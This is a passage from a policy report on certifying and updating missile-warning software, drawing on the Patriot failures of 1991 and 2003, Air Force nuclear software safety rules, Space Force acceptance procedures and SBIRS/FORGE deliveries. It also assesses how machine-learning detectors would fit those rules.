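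It is less clear that a corrected Patriot would have saved the soldiers. Army investigators called the software fault the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know. A second battery in range was out of service. Patriot's record against Scuds is also in dispute. Saǧlam cites a government finding that only about nine per cent of engagements had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (1999) defends a video analysis by two MIT scientists that contradicted the Army's much higher scores. If the fix had arrived in time, the battery would have had a chance to intercept the missile, though perhaps only a small one.

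### A Tornado classed as a missile

By 2003 the Army had improved Patriot's software and interceptors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

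The first was an RAF Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

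Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were "very broad", and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

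Several other failures had to coincide with the broad criteria. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power loss that the cockpit did not indicate. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode, though these might not have helped if the IFF had no power. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The planned route home did not take Patriot positions into account. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

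Leaving the decision to fire to the crew gave little protection against misidentification. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Broad classification criteria are especially dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the software misclassified only one observation in a million, it would misidentify several aircraft.

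In early April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 that it had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the Gulf War, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the Army should have stood the system down after the first shootdown. Doing so would have protected the pilot but left troops exposed to the missiles that Patriot was intercepting. Tightening only the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would have kept the missile defence running, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the software had classified it as a ballistic missile.

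### How far the two cases apply to nuclear warning

In 1991, Patriot's computer rejected a real missile at Dhahran because it was searching the wrong place. Delivering the software fix sooner would have helped. In 2003, the system classified a friendly aircraft over Kuwait as a threat because its threat criteria were too broad. Faster delivery would have made that problem worse if the update had added another broad threat class.

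Each case also involved some of the other's problem. A hurried change probably helped cause the 1991 fault. IFF had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that no one had robustly fixed this weakness.

Dhahran is the weaker comparison with nuclear warning, because a warning detector does not control interceptors and its users have more time. The Seattle Times reported that the battalion commander watched the Scud on a monitor as it came within about 20 miles of the air base, and saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. He had the right information, but a Scud covers 20 miles in roughly 20 seconds. A nuclear warning officer with a satellite report and no matching radar track could have several minutes to question the difference. An outdated detector could still leave leaders with fewer of those minutes, and they would lose the most time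 if the satellite software missed the launch.

Delivering software on cassettes by cargo flight is not much of a concern for a few fixed warning centres. But a finished fix can still wait for testing and approval, and crews need to know about the weakness in the meantime. For Patriot, it would have been enough to tell crews how many hours the system could safely run before a restart. With a learned detector, engineers may know that it misses a new missile without being able to say under what conditions. Their warning could then be as vague as the 21 February message, which did not specify how long a run was too long.

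The Tornado case applies more directly to nuclear warning, because in both the software informs people who then decide. Nuclear warning crews have more sources to compare, as officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but they have less information for defining a new threat. The British inquiry could ask for tighter criteria because Iraq's weapons were reasonably well known. Engineers who have seen three test flights of a new missile may have to choose between a broad definition that includes harmless rockets and a narrow one that misses the missile when it flies differently.

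A harmless rocket doesn't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The nearest equivalent to an IFF reply is advance notice of the launch, which can fail to reach the radar crews, just as the codes failed to reach the Patriot battery. In January 1995, Russian radar crews reported a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile attack. Norway had notified Russia of the launch, but the notice had not reached the crews.

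## The Air Force rules for certifying nuclear weapon software

In 1979 the Air Force put NORAD's 427M computers into service although they fell far short of their specification. The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual numbered 91-119 and changed in August 2022, now rules that out for nuclear weapon software. A programme office can submit only a complete release that meets every safety requirement, unless the safety authorities have approved an exception. For the most sensitive software, an outside team must check the release first. These rules probably don't apply to missile warning detectors. But they show publicly, step by step, how the United States changes software when a mistake could help set off a nuclear weapon, so they give a good idea of what holding a learned detector to that standard would take.

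### Software that can arm or launch a weapon

Manual 91-119 covers software that handles the data used to aim, authorize, ready, fire or drop a nuclear weapon, to monitor its use, or to make it safe. It also covers software that interfaces with such software, along with some test equipment and facility systems. The manual's definition of software includes scripts, configuration files, external parameters and data files, and the logic loaded onto programmable chips.

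The rules center on the critical signal, an action or message that deliberately helps ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. Examples are the code that authorizes a warhead, the crew's consent to prearm it, the ignition of a ground-launched missile's motors and the release of a bomb from an aircraft. Each signal starts with an authorized person's act, which the manual calls human intent, and ends with an effect on the weapon. Software may send the final, irreversible launch or release signal only after two distinct human affirmations.

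Software is "nuclear critical" if it can start or alter a critical signal, or block the command that makes a weapon safe. Software that only carries an encrypted signal it cannot interpret or usefully change is not nuclear critical.

### Does warning software fall inside?

The phrase "monitor the use of a nuclear weapon" almost certainly refers to a crew monitoring its own weapon, although out of context it could describe a satellite looking for enemy missiles. The scope clause refers to the chapter on critical signals for clarification, and that chapter lists no warning of an attack. It also exempts aircraft mission planning software, because human intent begins when the operator enters the targeting data into the weapon system. If software that helps plan a nuclear strike is used too early in the process to need this certification, a detector that reports to people who have not yet decided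 anything is used even earlier.

Most of the related documents support this reading. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) defines a nuclear weapon system as a delivery vehicle, its weapons, and their support equipment, facilities and services. A US Air Force policy directive (2017) lists missiles, bombers, fighters and nuclear communications as weapon systems, and puts missile warning in a separate group of support forces. However, *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* quotes joint doctrine that includes tactical warning and attack assessment systems in the nuclear command and control system. But the manual applies to nuclear weapon systems, and a system can belong to nuclear command and control without being part of one.

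The Air Force amended the certification instruction on 17 March 2026 but did not change this boundary. According to its summary, the amendment added a tool for submitting and tracking certification requests, put the links to the list of certified items in one place, and updated references and terms. The summary does not mention warning systems or AI. The instruction's references still include the 2012 edition of Manual 91-119, which the 2020 edition replaced.

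The 2019 instruction on nuclear command includes sensors in the "system of systems" for nuclear command, but its configuration control board manages only the communications equipment. The U.S. Air Force certifies that equipment's baseline after a technical assessment that it will perform "in a known and understood manner". Engineers also have to document its interfaces with external sensors, and acquisition offices have to coordinate changes to the outside systems it depends on. So a warning update that changed the format of outgoing messages might well need this coordination, while a retrained detector that sent the same kinds of messages might not, even if it sent them in response to different events.

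The nuclear weapons branch of the Air Force Safety Center makes the final decision on where the software manual applies. The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2020), the companion manual on hardware and system design, explains that another instruction, 91-101, lists what needs certification. It limits nuclear safety design certification to designs and modifications that affect nuclear surety, meaning the safety, security and control of the weapons themselves. This suggests that a detector does not need this certification and that the Space Force's acceptance decision matters far more to it. That would change if engineers fed a detector's output directly into nuclear critical software. They would also face a design rule against systems that automatically ready a weapon unless an operator intervenes.

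### Three levels of checking

The safety branch decides how thoroughly someone must check each piece of software.

| Level | Typical trigger | Who checks | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check analysis | The software starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that does | Independent team | Correct function, unintended actions and sabotage |
| Technical evaluation | The software passes on targeting data, supplies navigation data or tests weapon components | Independent team | Correct function and compliance with safety requirements |
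| Regression testing | An update to other software might disturb nuclear critical software | Usually the developer | Changes in how critical signals behave |

A complicated release can need all three levels, each on different components. The two independent levels differ mainly in what the checkers assume about the developer. In a technical evaluation they assume that any faults are accidental, while in a cross-check analysis they also look for deliberate faults and guard their own work against sabotage.

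Moving the software to a different processor or rebuilding it with different tools triggers a full check, even if the source code hasn't changed. Several individually harmless changes to uncertified components, spread over several releases, can require a regression test if the safety branch thinks that together they might affect a critical signal.

When a programme office modifies software that needs a cross-check analysis, the team has to examine both the new code and every component that interfaces with the software. The Patriot clock fault is a good argument for this rule. If Skeel is right, a reviewer who read only the new time conversion routine would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in code that still used the old one.

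One exemption resembles dual phenomenology. A component that supplies navigation data normally needs a technical evaluation, but it is exempt if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that rely on different physical effects, such as an inertial system and a radar. The software that merges the sources would most likely need the stricter cross-check analysis. The manual makes no such rule for warning systems, but by analogy, satellite and radar detectors that check each other might justify lighter review of each, while the software that correlates their reports would warrant the heaviest.

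### Keeping the checkers apart from the developers

For the two independent levels, the checkers must be separate from the developer in management, finances and technical work. The two groups can't belong to the same company. If both work for the government, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency.

A developer also can't put a former checker on the same programme until three years after that person last worked for the checking team. If the latest release cycle was longer than three years, the longer period applies. The developer may still hire the former checker for other work. Checkers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not share their test plans or methods with the developer. Their fault reports should not reveal which procedure exposed the fault.

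The manual gives no explicit reason for this secrecy, but machine learning engineers similarly keep test data away from the people who train a model. A developer who knows the test can build software that passes it without being any safer. The ban on moving staff also protects the test, because people who moved would remember the methods.

Both kinds of independent check should end with a bit-for-bit comparison. The checkers compile the source code themselves, using tools they obtained from the original suppliers, and compare the result with the program the developer delivered. If every bit matches, the delivered program came from the source code they examined, with nothing added.

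A corrupted compiler could defeat this comparison, since both groups should use the same tools and would produce the same corrupted program. The US Air Force therefore requires developers to buy such tools in a way that prevents the seller or anyone tampering with them from learning that the tools are for a nuclear weapon.

### How a change gets onto the certified list

Nuclear safety design certification is one part of a longer process with four phases: identification, execution, fielding and sustainment. The programme office starts the process with a nuclear certification impact statement, which describes the planned change and its likely effects. The office must submit the statement at least 45 days before it asks companies for proposals or reaches an equivalent milestone. The certification authorities then either reply that the change has no impact or draw up a plan that sets out what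 the office must prove.

In the execution phase, the office gathers the evidence. Besides the safety design, the plan may call for proof that the system is compatible with the weapon, new operating rules, revised technical manuals and an inspection of the first unit to use the system. When this work is complete, the Air Force adds the item to its Master Nuclear Certification List. Units may use only certified items in nuclear operations. The Air Force updates the list on the last working day of each month, and more often when operations require it. The instruction sets no overall deadline for the process, so readers can't use it to calculate how long a typical change takes.

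A certified item stays in the sustainment phase until someone modifies, decertifies or retires it. Any modification that affects its certification sends it back to the identification phase. Officials also monitor inspection results and deficiency reports, which can lead to a modification. But the instruction does not make a certification expire when the outside world changes. That is reasonable for bomb-release software, because the bomb and the aircraft change only when the Air Force changes them. A detector under the same rules could become outdated and remain certified until someone reported the problem as a deficiency.

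Under the companion manual, operational systems don't have to meet newer safety criteria merely because the US Air Force has issued them, but a modified system must conform to the current criteria as necessary. A small update could therefore require extra work unrelated to the update, which may be another reason to leave old software alone.

### Frequent updates behind a partition

In the 2022 change, the Air Force added an attachment on continuous delivery, the practice of releasing software in small, frequent steps through a largely automated pipeline. The attachment lets developers organise their work however they like, including in short cycles, but restricts what they put into operation.

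Programme offices cannot use continuous delivery for any software that needs a cross-check analysis or a technical evaluation. Continuous delivery assumes that testing by the developer and the programme office is enough. For nuclear critical software, the US Air Force considers that assumption contrary to Pentagon policy, which calls for additional safeguards. A continuous authorization to operate would not exempt them, because it covers only cybersecurity.

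An office also cannot avoid this by certifying one component at a time, because the safety branch certifies the release as a whole. Two components that are safe separately may interact badly, and a fault in one can damage another that shares its processor or memory.

Other software in the same weapon system can change often if the design meets several conditions:

1. The nuclear critical software runs on separate processors, or in a part of memory that the operating system walls off from everything else.
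2. It accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
3. It may send status information out, but only over a one-way link and on its own schedule. The other software can't ask for the information, because a request would itself be an input.
4. Critical signals that leave its control are encrypted, and the software outside has no means of decrypting them.
5. The independent team reviews this design, the release process and the regression testing.
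6. Automated regression tests run on every release, and the office may not cut them short to meet a schedule.

If the safety branch and the independent team agree that the design meets these conditions, the office should be able to update the outer software regularly without a new certification each time. The branch can still order a new check of the unchanged nuclear critical software if enough changes to the outer software accumulate.

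This arrangement works for a maintenance display or a log of weapon status, which only needs to receive information. It fits a detector badly, because a detector exists to send information to the people and systems that act on it. If nuclear critical software used the detector's output directly, information would flow in the forbidden direction, and the detector could not be on the frequently updated side. Currently the output goes to people instead, which is probably why frequent detector updates are compatible with these rules.

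### A learned detector under these rules

The manual does not mention machine learning, so this part is all inference. Suppose engineers connected a learned detector to nuclear critical software and the safety branch ordered a cross-check analysis.

The detector's weights would count as software because the definition includes data files that affect what the system does. The Air Force could put into service only the exact file that had passed, so changing a single weight would create a new, uncertified version. The same rules would apply to a template library, because each new missile template is also data, although a checker can read a template, unlike the weights.

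The rules would prevent online learning, in which a detector keeps adjusting its weights while in use. A detector that learned in service would soon differ from its certified baseline. The manual also requires memory protection that makes constants read-only, and frozen weights are constants. The ban on self-modifying code might not be enough to exclude online learning, because it covers a program's instructions and an engineer could argue that weights are only data.

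Retraining outside the live system would be legal, but every retrained version would be a modification. For each one, the programme office would have to submit a new impact statement, and the independent team would have to examine the detector and everything that interfaces with it. If the detector were retrained to recognise one new missile, the office could not certify that change separately from the rest of the detector.

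Engineers could probably build a learned detector that satisfies the rules on programming. The manual allows Ada, C and C++, and it bars programs that finish compiling as they run. It also bars general-purpose computers from affecting critical signals. Many learned detectors are first written in Python on ordinary servers, but engineers can export a finished network as fixed tables of numbers in a C program and run it on a dedicated processor. With frozen weights and a fixed order of calculation, the network always gives the same output for the same input.

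The bit-for-bit comparison is harder, because somebody would have to decide what counts as the source code. If the weights file counts, the checkers compile the C program with the weights included and will get a match easily. That match would prove nothing about where the weights came from. If the training data and the training procedure count instead, the checkers have to repeat the training and arrive at identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double precision,

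$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001 \quad\text{but}\quad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

Training on parallel processors often adds numbers in a varying order, which creates tiny differences that millions of steps can magnify. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. The second reading makes more sense for a cross-check analysis. Someone who added a few mislabelled tracks to the training data might train the detector to miss one kind of launch, and no one could tell from the weights file.

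The inspection requirements are the hardest for a learned detector to meet. Source code, including machine-generated code, "should be intelligible and easily audited" by the checkers, and a table of a million weights is neither. This is not an outright ban, because "should" leaves more room than the "shall" that marks the manual's binding requirements, and a programme office can apply for a deviation. But a cross-check team must also verify that the system performs its authorized functions "and nothing else". For flash memory, the manual accepts one hard-to-verify technique if the developer tests it on every possible combination of addresses. Nobody could test a detector on every possible input, because a brightness curve of 100 measurements, each with 256 possible levels, can take $256^{100}$ forms, which is more than $10^{240}$.

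The manual's preferred test for unused code would also reveal little. Testers run the program and confirm that every statement executes at least once. A network's program is a few short loops of multiplication and addition, so testers might execute nearly all of it with a single track and learn almost nothing about how the detector handles other tracks.

Every detector makes some errors. The companion manual sets numerical limits on the inadvertent activation of critical functions, but Manual 91-119 sets no limit on how often software may mistake one object for another. The programme office and the safety branch would have to agree on acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections before anyone could judge whether a detector had passed.

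### Do these rules suit a detector?

The argument for strict rules is that the Air Force is trying to prevent an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, and a developer's own tests are a weak defence against a fault that the developer overlooked or planted. The Air Force points out that regulators of civil aircraft and nuclear power plants also require independent checking.

Under the manual, a critical signal can't consist entirely of zeros, and flipping two bits in a valid signal must not produce another valid one. These rules would have been useful at NORAD in June 1980, when a failing chip there turned zeros into twos in line-check messages. The digits 0 and 2 differ by a single bit in the usual binary codes. NORAD's format would have failed both rules if they had applied to warning messages.

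The Air Force wrote the manual for code whose logic a person can read, so its rules on intelligible source code and unused statements are poorly suited to a learned detector. A team could take months to audit the C program around the detector, find no faults, and learn very little about whether the detector recognises a new missile. The audit would still add to the update lag. The other rules are much better suited. Outside checkers, secret tests, control of the exact version and a search for sabotage make sense for a learned detector, perhaps more than for ordinary code, because so much depends on testing when nobody can read the logic.

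More fundamentally, the manual's idea of safety does not fit warning software. The manual treats a failure to pass on a launch signal as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem, because the weapon stays inert. When nuclear critical software finds a fault from which it can't recover, it has to stop all critical signals and return to a known safe state. A detector has no such state, because it misses launches if it stops reporting and raises false alarms if it reports too readily. Delaying updates does not make launch-control software less safe, but an unchanged detector gets worse as new missiles appear.

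A warning programme that adopted the better half of these rules would still lack test data. The independent team has to test with data that accurately represent operational use. The Air Force can generate as much of this data as it wants for a bomber's software, but the Hwasong-18 flew only three times in 2023. If the developer trained the detector on all three flights, the checkers would have no new real flight to test it on. If the checkers held one back, the developer would lose a third of the real examples, and the checkers would still have only one real flight for testing.

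## How the Space Force accepts a change to warning software

The main approval a retrained detector needs is probably the Space Force's operational acceptance. The rules are public and consist of Instruction 13-604 from August 2023, a supplement from May 2025 and a memo from July 2026, which appear together in Combat Forces Command's *HQ CFC Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 13-604_SPOCSUP, System Acceptance, 2 May 2025* (2026). Combat Forces Command, formerly Space Operations Command, includes the units that operate the warning satellites and radars. The rules set out who has to agree to a change and what evidence they should consider, but do not limit how many launches a detector may miss or how many false alarms it may raise.

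### Six steps from the engineers to the crew

Suppose engineers have retrained a detector to recognise a new solid-fuel missile. The instruction has six steps for the new version:

1. **Entry.** The programme manager notifies Space Force headquarters that the change is coming.
2. **Integrated test.** Testers check that the software works, suits its users and can survive an attack. Space Training and Readiness Command, which is independent of the developers, runs tests of its own, including simulated cyberattacks.
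3. **Fielding decision.** Acquisition officials authorise the release, and the operating command accepts or rejects it. If the command accepts, its unit takes over day-to-day responsibility.
4. **Readiness development.** Crews train on the new version and use it for a trial period.
5. **Operational acceptance.** An official decides whether the software can support its real mission.
6. **Force presentation.** The Space Force can now offer the system to a combatant command.

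Between the decision to field a detector and the later decision to accept it, a unit can use the detector for tests and training, but normally not for operations that a combatant command directs.

The text lets the receiving commander decide that a change needs no formal test. The unit then only has to estimate whether it is ready to receive the change, which would not measure how well a detector works. It would be surprising if anyone skipped the test for a warning detector.

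### Is retraining a modification or a patch?

Under the instruction, a modification is a change that adds or removes a function, improves technical performance, or alters how a system fits or connects with others. Modifications need an acceptance decision. Work is exempt if it uses only operation and maintenance money and preserves "a previously established performance" through routine, recurring maintenance that addresses product quality or known vulnerabilities. The instruction's example is software version patching.

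Retraining a detector to recognise a new missile looks like a modification because it adds a capability, and the detector had no established performance against a missile that did not exist when testers last examined it. It seems a weak argument to say that the established performance was catching, say, 98 per cent of the world's missiles and that retraining preserves that figure, though a programme office could make it. The new missile is neither a quality problem in the software nor a vulnerability in the usual cybersecurity sense. Retraining could also have weakened the detector's performance on older missiles.

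A harder case is an infrared sensor that slowly loses sensitivity. Engineers might retrain the detector on recent recordings of familiar missiles only to restore the original detection rate. The purpose would be maintenance, so the change might count as a patch if it were also funded as maintenance. But the new weights could contain the same kinds of faults as any other retrained version. The exemption depends on a change's purpose and funding, which are poor guides to how much a learned detector's behaviour might change. The programme manager, the command's staff and the operating unit decide together how to treat each change.

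Some changes might not need an acceptance decision, because unit commanders can approve changes to how a system operates within its approved configuration. If the certified baseline included an adjustable threshold, a commander could presumably lower it under this authority, even though that might raise the false alarm rate more than a small retraining would.

### Who decides

The 2025 supplement assigns the decision mainly by the type and size of the programme that delivers the software.

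| Who decides | What they decide on |
|---|---|
| The command's deputy commander, or its assistant deputy commander for operations | The largest programmes, urgent purchases, large rapid prototypes, systems from other services, and software programmes with at least $525 million in development funding |
| The assistant deputy commander for operations, or a staff director within their own area | Smaller programmes, software programmes below $525 million, and capabilities that several units share |
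| The commander or deputy commander of a mission delta, a unit responsible for one mission | Permanent modifications of existing weapon systems |

The Space Force's chief operations officer can direct that an acceptance decision be made at the service level. Headquarters can also reserve acceptance decisions on high-risk deliveries for itself.

Delta 4 is the unit for missile warning, according to a mission directive from Space Operations Command (2022). By default, its commander would decide whether to accept a retrained detector for a system already in service, but headquarters would decide if the same weights came as part of a large development programme. The risk of a false alarm would be the same either way, so headquarters has a good reason to make the decision in both cases. Its leaders can consider "strategic implications and operational risk" when they move a decision to a higher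 or lower level, but no public source shows what they do for detectors.

### Thirty criteria or eight

New systems and major upgrades go through a longer fielding process, set out in Space Operations Command's supplement *Combat Force Proponent* (2025). The supplement suggests 30 items for officials to consider when writing acceptance criteria for these systems and upgrades. For a "sustainment modification" to a system already in use, it offers eight standard criteria.

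| Subject | New system or major upgrade | Sustainment modification |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Measures from the original requirements | Data quality, such as timeliness |
| Test results | The system and its crew can carry out the mission | Acceptable effectiveness, suitability and performance |
| Crews | A training plan, and trained and certified crews | Any training the change makes necessary |
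| Cybersecurity | A current authorization to operate and nine further criteria | A valid authorization and a check of the change's effect on security |
| Support | Funding, staff, facilities and spares | Changes to spares |
| Effect on the existing mission | No separate item | No degradation |

The supplement does not precisely define the boundary between the two groups. Replacing a template library with a learned detector for the first time would probably count as a major upgrade, while retraining that detector on one more missile would probably count as a sustainment modification.

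The shorter list suits retraining, because a new weights file doesn't need new buildings or spare parts. But the list's examples of data quality don't include false alarms or missed detections. Officials can add criteria, and for a learned detector they would need to add a separate miss rate for each known missile type, because the average could stay low even if the detector began missing a rare type.

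The last of the eight criteria requires confidence that the modification "causes no degradation to the system/mission". Suppose the old detector catches 196 of 200 recorded launches of familiar missiles, while the retrained one catches 195 but also catches most launches of the new missile. The retrained detector fails if the criterion forbids any drop in performance, but passes easily if the criterion refers to the mission as a whole. Officials should decide which reading applies before testing, because afterwards they could choose the one that gives the result they want.

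### The trial period and the way back

Before a trial starts, a review panel meets, usually chaired by the official who will decide whether to accept the change. The supplement's suggested entry conditions include good test results, trained crews, an authorization to operate and agreed procedures for returning to the old version. The official can approve entry conditionally, for example when a check is possible only after technicians have loaded the software on the live system, but the unit must meet the condition before the trial begins.

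The panel meets again at the end of the trial to review how the software performed, and the software is normally accepted when it exits the trial. The official can waive this second meeting for a low-risk modification with a short trial, such as the supplement's example of 72 hours. The official sets the exit conditions at the start, and the unit later reports that it met them. A 72-hour trial could easily end without a launch of the missile that prompted the retraining.

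The approving official sets the length of each trial in an acceptance plan. The lengths for current detectors are not public, but older cases give an idea. Los Angeles Air Force Base's *SBIRS GEO-2 Achieves AFSPC Operational Acceptance* describes a warning satellite that entered its trial on 21 October and had been accepted by 25 November. According to DOT&E, an eleven-week operational test of new ground software in 2016 overlapped with the software's trial period, while the old ground system kept running. The testers used real events, simulations and recordings of earlier events, but their report is classified.

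Under the current instruction, crews may not normally carry out operations for a combatant command on a system still in trial. Warning satellites serve those commands all the time, so a trial of warning software needs either the old version running alongside it or an exception. Combat Forces Command allows exceptions, for instance when a ground system in trial has to control satellites already in operational use.

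The memo that opens a trial must record the fallback procedures and how long it takes to return to the old version. The supplement recommends considering whether to let someone close to operations, possibly the crew commander on shift, order the return. With a learned detector, returning might require little more than reloading the previous weights file, if the new version had not also changed the message formats.

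Fallback probably protects better against false alarms than against missed detections. The supplement describes it as a response to a catastrophic failure, and a crew would quickly notice a false report of an attack. They would not notice a launch the new detector missed unless the old detector or a radar reported it.

### Using a detector before acceptance

The instruction allows two departures from the normal order. In "early use", a combatant command with an operational need for a system uses it while it is still in development. Development and testing continue, and the system must still go through acceptance. This might happen if a country brought a new missile into service during a crisis and only the unfinished detector could recognise it.

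"Rapid deployment" is for capabilities that meet a formally declared urgent need. Officials tailor the tests and complete the acceptance process faster. The Army's hurried Patriot updates of 1991 show both the benefit and the risk of this.

Under the 2023 instruction, the chief operations officer must approve both departures. The 2025 supplement, however, delegates early-use decisions within the command to the officials listed in its table. It is unclear from the two texts how low-ranking an official can make that decision for a warning detector.

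### Accepting software with known faults

At the end of the process, the official can accept the software, reject it or accept it with liens. A lien is a formal record that the software has not met one of the acceptance criteria. Each lien has to name the person or office that will fix the problem.

Under Combat Forces Command's memo of 24 July 2026, a lien must describe the fault and its effect on operations, give dated steps for correcting it, and identify the money and people for the work. Only the authority that accepted the system can close the lien, unless it formally delegates that power. If the work will run more than 30 days late, the responsible office must request an extension, explain the delay and give a new plan. The memo sets no maximum age for a lien and does not withdraw acceptance when a deadline passes. The memo expires after a year unless a revised rule replaces it sooner.

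The command's sample lien is for a military data link that froze when more than 500 friendly units were present, although it was required to track 1,000 objects. The sample allows three months for the repair and describes the system until then as "not operationally suitable for deployment in a major theater of war." Liens apply only to accepted systems, so in this example officials accepted a system they considered unfit for a major war.

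The Air Force did something similar with NORAD's 427M computers in 1979. Liens improve on that, because somebody has to take responsibility for each fault and set a date for fixing it. But with a detector, that date may be impossible to keep. If the unmet criterion is a successful test against five real flights of a new missile, and the other country has flown it three times, the programme office can't schedule the two remaining flights.

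Liens are not meant for the most serious faults. The instruction requires the programme office to clear "Category 1" deficiencies before acceptance, with rare exceptions, though the supplement's criteria also allow "an acceptable mitigation strategy". Category 1 includes faults that critically restrict a unit's combat readiness and have no viable workaround. A detector's inability to recognise a new missile might seem to qualify, but an official could count radar as a workaround because it would pick up the missile later, even though leaders would lose several minutes of warning.

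### Strategic Command's certification

A sensor needs more than operational acceptance before its data can enter the national warning network. For the satellites, US Strategic Command, the combatant command responsible for nuclear forces, has granted a separate certification. The clearest public example is the second SBIRS infrared payload in a highly elliptical orbit, a stretched path that gives it long views of the far north. In July 2009, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Second SBIRS Payload Nears Operational Certification* reported that the Air Force had accepted the payload and that Strategic Command's certification was the final step.

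The certification came on 7 August. Wade explains in *USSTRATCOM accepts America's newest missile warning payload* that it allowed operators to send launch reports from the payload into the strategic and regional warning networks. It covered the ground systems as well as the sensor, and it showed that they could provide "timely, accurate and unambiguous warning data", according to the manufacturer's announcement in SatNews (2009).

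No public document defines "timely", "accurate" and "unambiguous" numerically. "Timely" presumably means that the report leaves leaders enough time to act, and "accurate" that it has the right launch point, missile type and threatened area. The meaning of "unambiguous" is clearer because of a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Regional commanders wanted the fastest possible reports of short-range missiles and accepted more false reports in return. The instruction contrasts this with the unambiguous reporting it requires for strategic warning. The same satellites and ground station served both purposes, so a single retrained detector might have to meet both standards, perhaps with a separate threshold for each.

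Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded, and that a system designed around unambiguous information is likely to mislead its users. This is a fair criticism of the word, but the 2011 instruction states that the balance between detection and mistaken reports is adjustable and that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". "Unambiguous" must therefore allow some rate of false alarms. That rate is not public, and censors removed the instruction's ten measures of effectiveness for regional warning from the released version.

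Strategic Command may no longer be the certifying authority. In 2011 one of its staff offices certified the satellite data under an instruction, but Hayes cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. DOT&E's *Space-Based Infrared System Program (SBIRS)* (2019) still named Strategic Command as the system's primary customer. By 2022, Delta 4 was supplying its data to the warning centres of US Space Command, a separate combatant command.

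It is also unclear whether retraining a detector would require a new certification. Some review seems likely, because the 2009 certification included the ground systems and Strategic Command strictly controlled the warning network through configuration control boards. But fully certifying every release would make frequent updates very slow.

The detailed rules were probably in two instructions on change control and testing, one from Strategic Command and one from NORAD. The 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling* (2017), a set of rules for radar units, cites both, but neither appears to be public. The wing's own rules required outside testers to coordinate with the units at least six weeks before the main categories of test. The testers also had to contact the unit's test manager at least an hour before a test started, or the unit would cancel it.

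## The US move to faster missile warning software: SBIRS, FORGE and software factories

The Space Force wants to update its missile warning software in small steps, at least once a year, instead of in large blocks several years apart. So far it has made more visible progress on the underlying computers and operating systems than on detection itself. The Pentagon is also trying to speed up cybersecurity approval, a common cause of delay for military software, but that approval does not establish whether a new version can still recognise a missile.

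### Deliveries since 2016

The public record gives dates for eight deliveries. Six concern the warning satellites, one the displays in Cheyenne Mountain and one a new radar.

| Accepted or fielded | Delivery | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | SBIRS Block 10 | One ground system processes data from all the warning satellites |
| June 2018 | Cheyenne Mountain displays | Displays can read all the warning messages they receive |
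| 29 August 2019 | SBIRS Block 20 | Better detection of dim targets |
| By 18 April 2024 | SBIRS release 23-1 | New hardware and operating system |
| April 2024 | FORGE Delivery 1 | New platform for processing software |
| 25 April 2025 | SBIRS mobile ground stations | Replacement for a 1960s mobile system |
| 23 September 2025 | FORGE Delivery 2 | New processing of satellite data |
| 4 December 2025 | Long Range Discrimination Radar | New radar in Alaska |

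Block 20 is the best documented of these, thanks to DOT&E's *FY19 Air Force Programs*. Its software suppressed the background in infrared images more effectively, to make dimmer targets stand out. The contractor and the programme office tested it from 5 December 2018 to 28 February 2019, and the Air Force's operational testers did so from 8 April to 12 July. The operational testers reused data from the earlier period for 74 per cent of their measures, which DOT&E estimated saved 37 days. They published a classified report on 28 August. The Air Force accepted Block 20 the next day, while DOT&E was still evaluating the data.

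Block 20 took 267 days to go from its first test to acceptance. If it had included a learned detector, and engineers had frozen the training data when testing began, the data would have been almost nine months old at acceptance.

Even so, the Air Force could not emulate some emerging threats, and DOT&E expected this to make it harder to judge how Block 20 would perform against them. More weeks of the same testing would not have solved this problem. Block 20 also missed the thresholds for some operational measures, although DOT&E's first impression was that it performed well.

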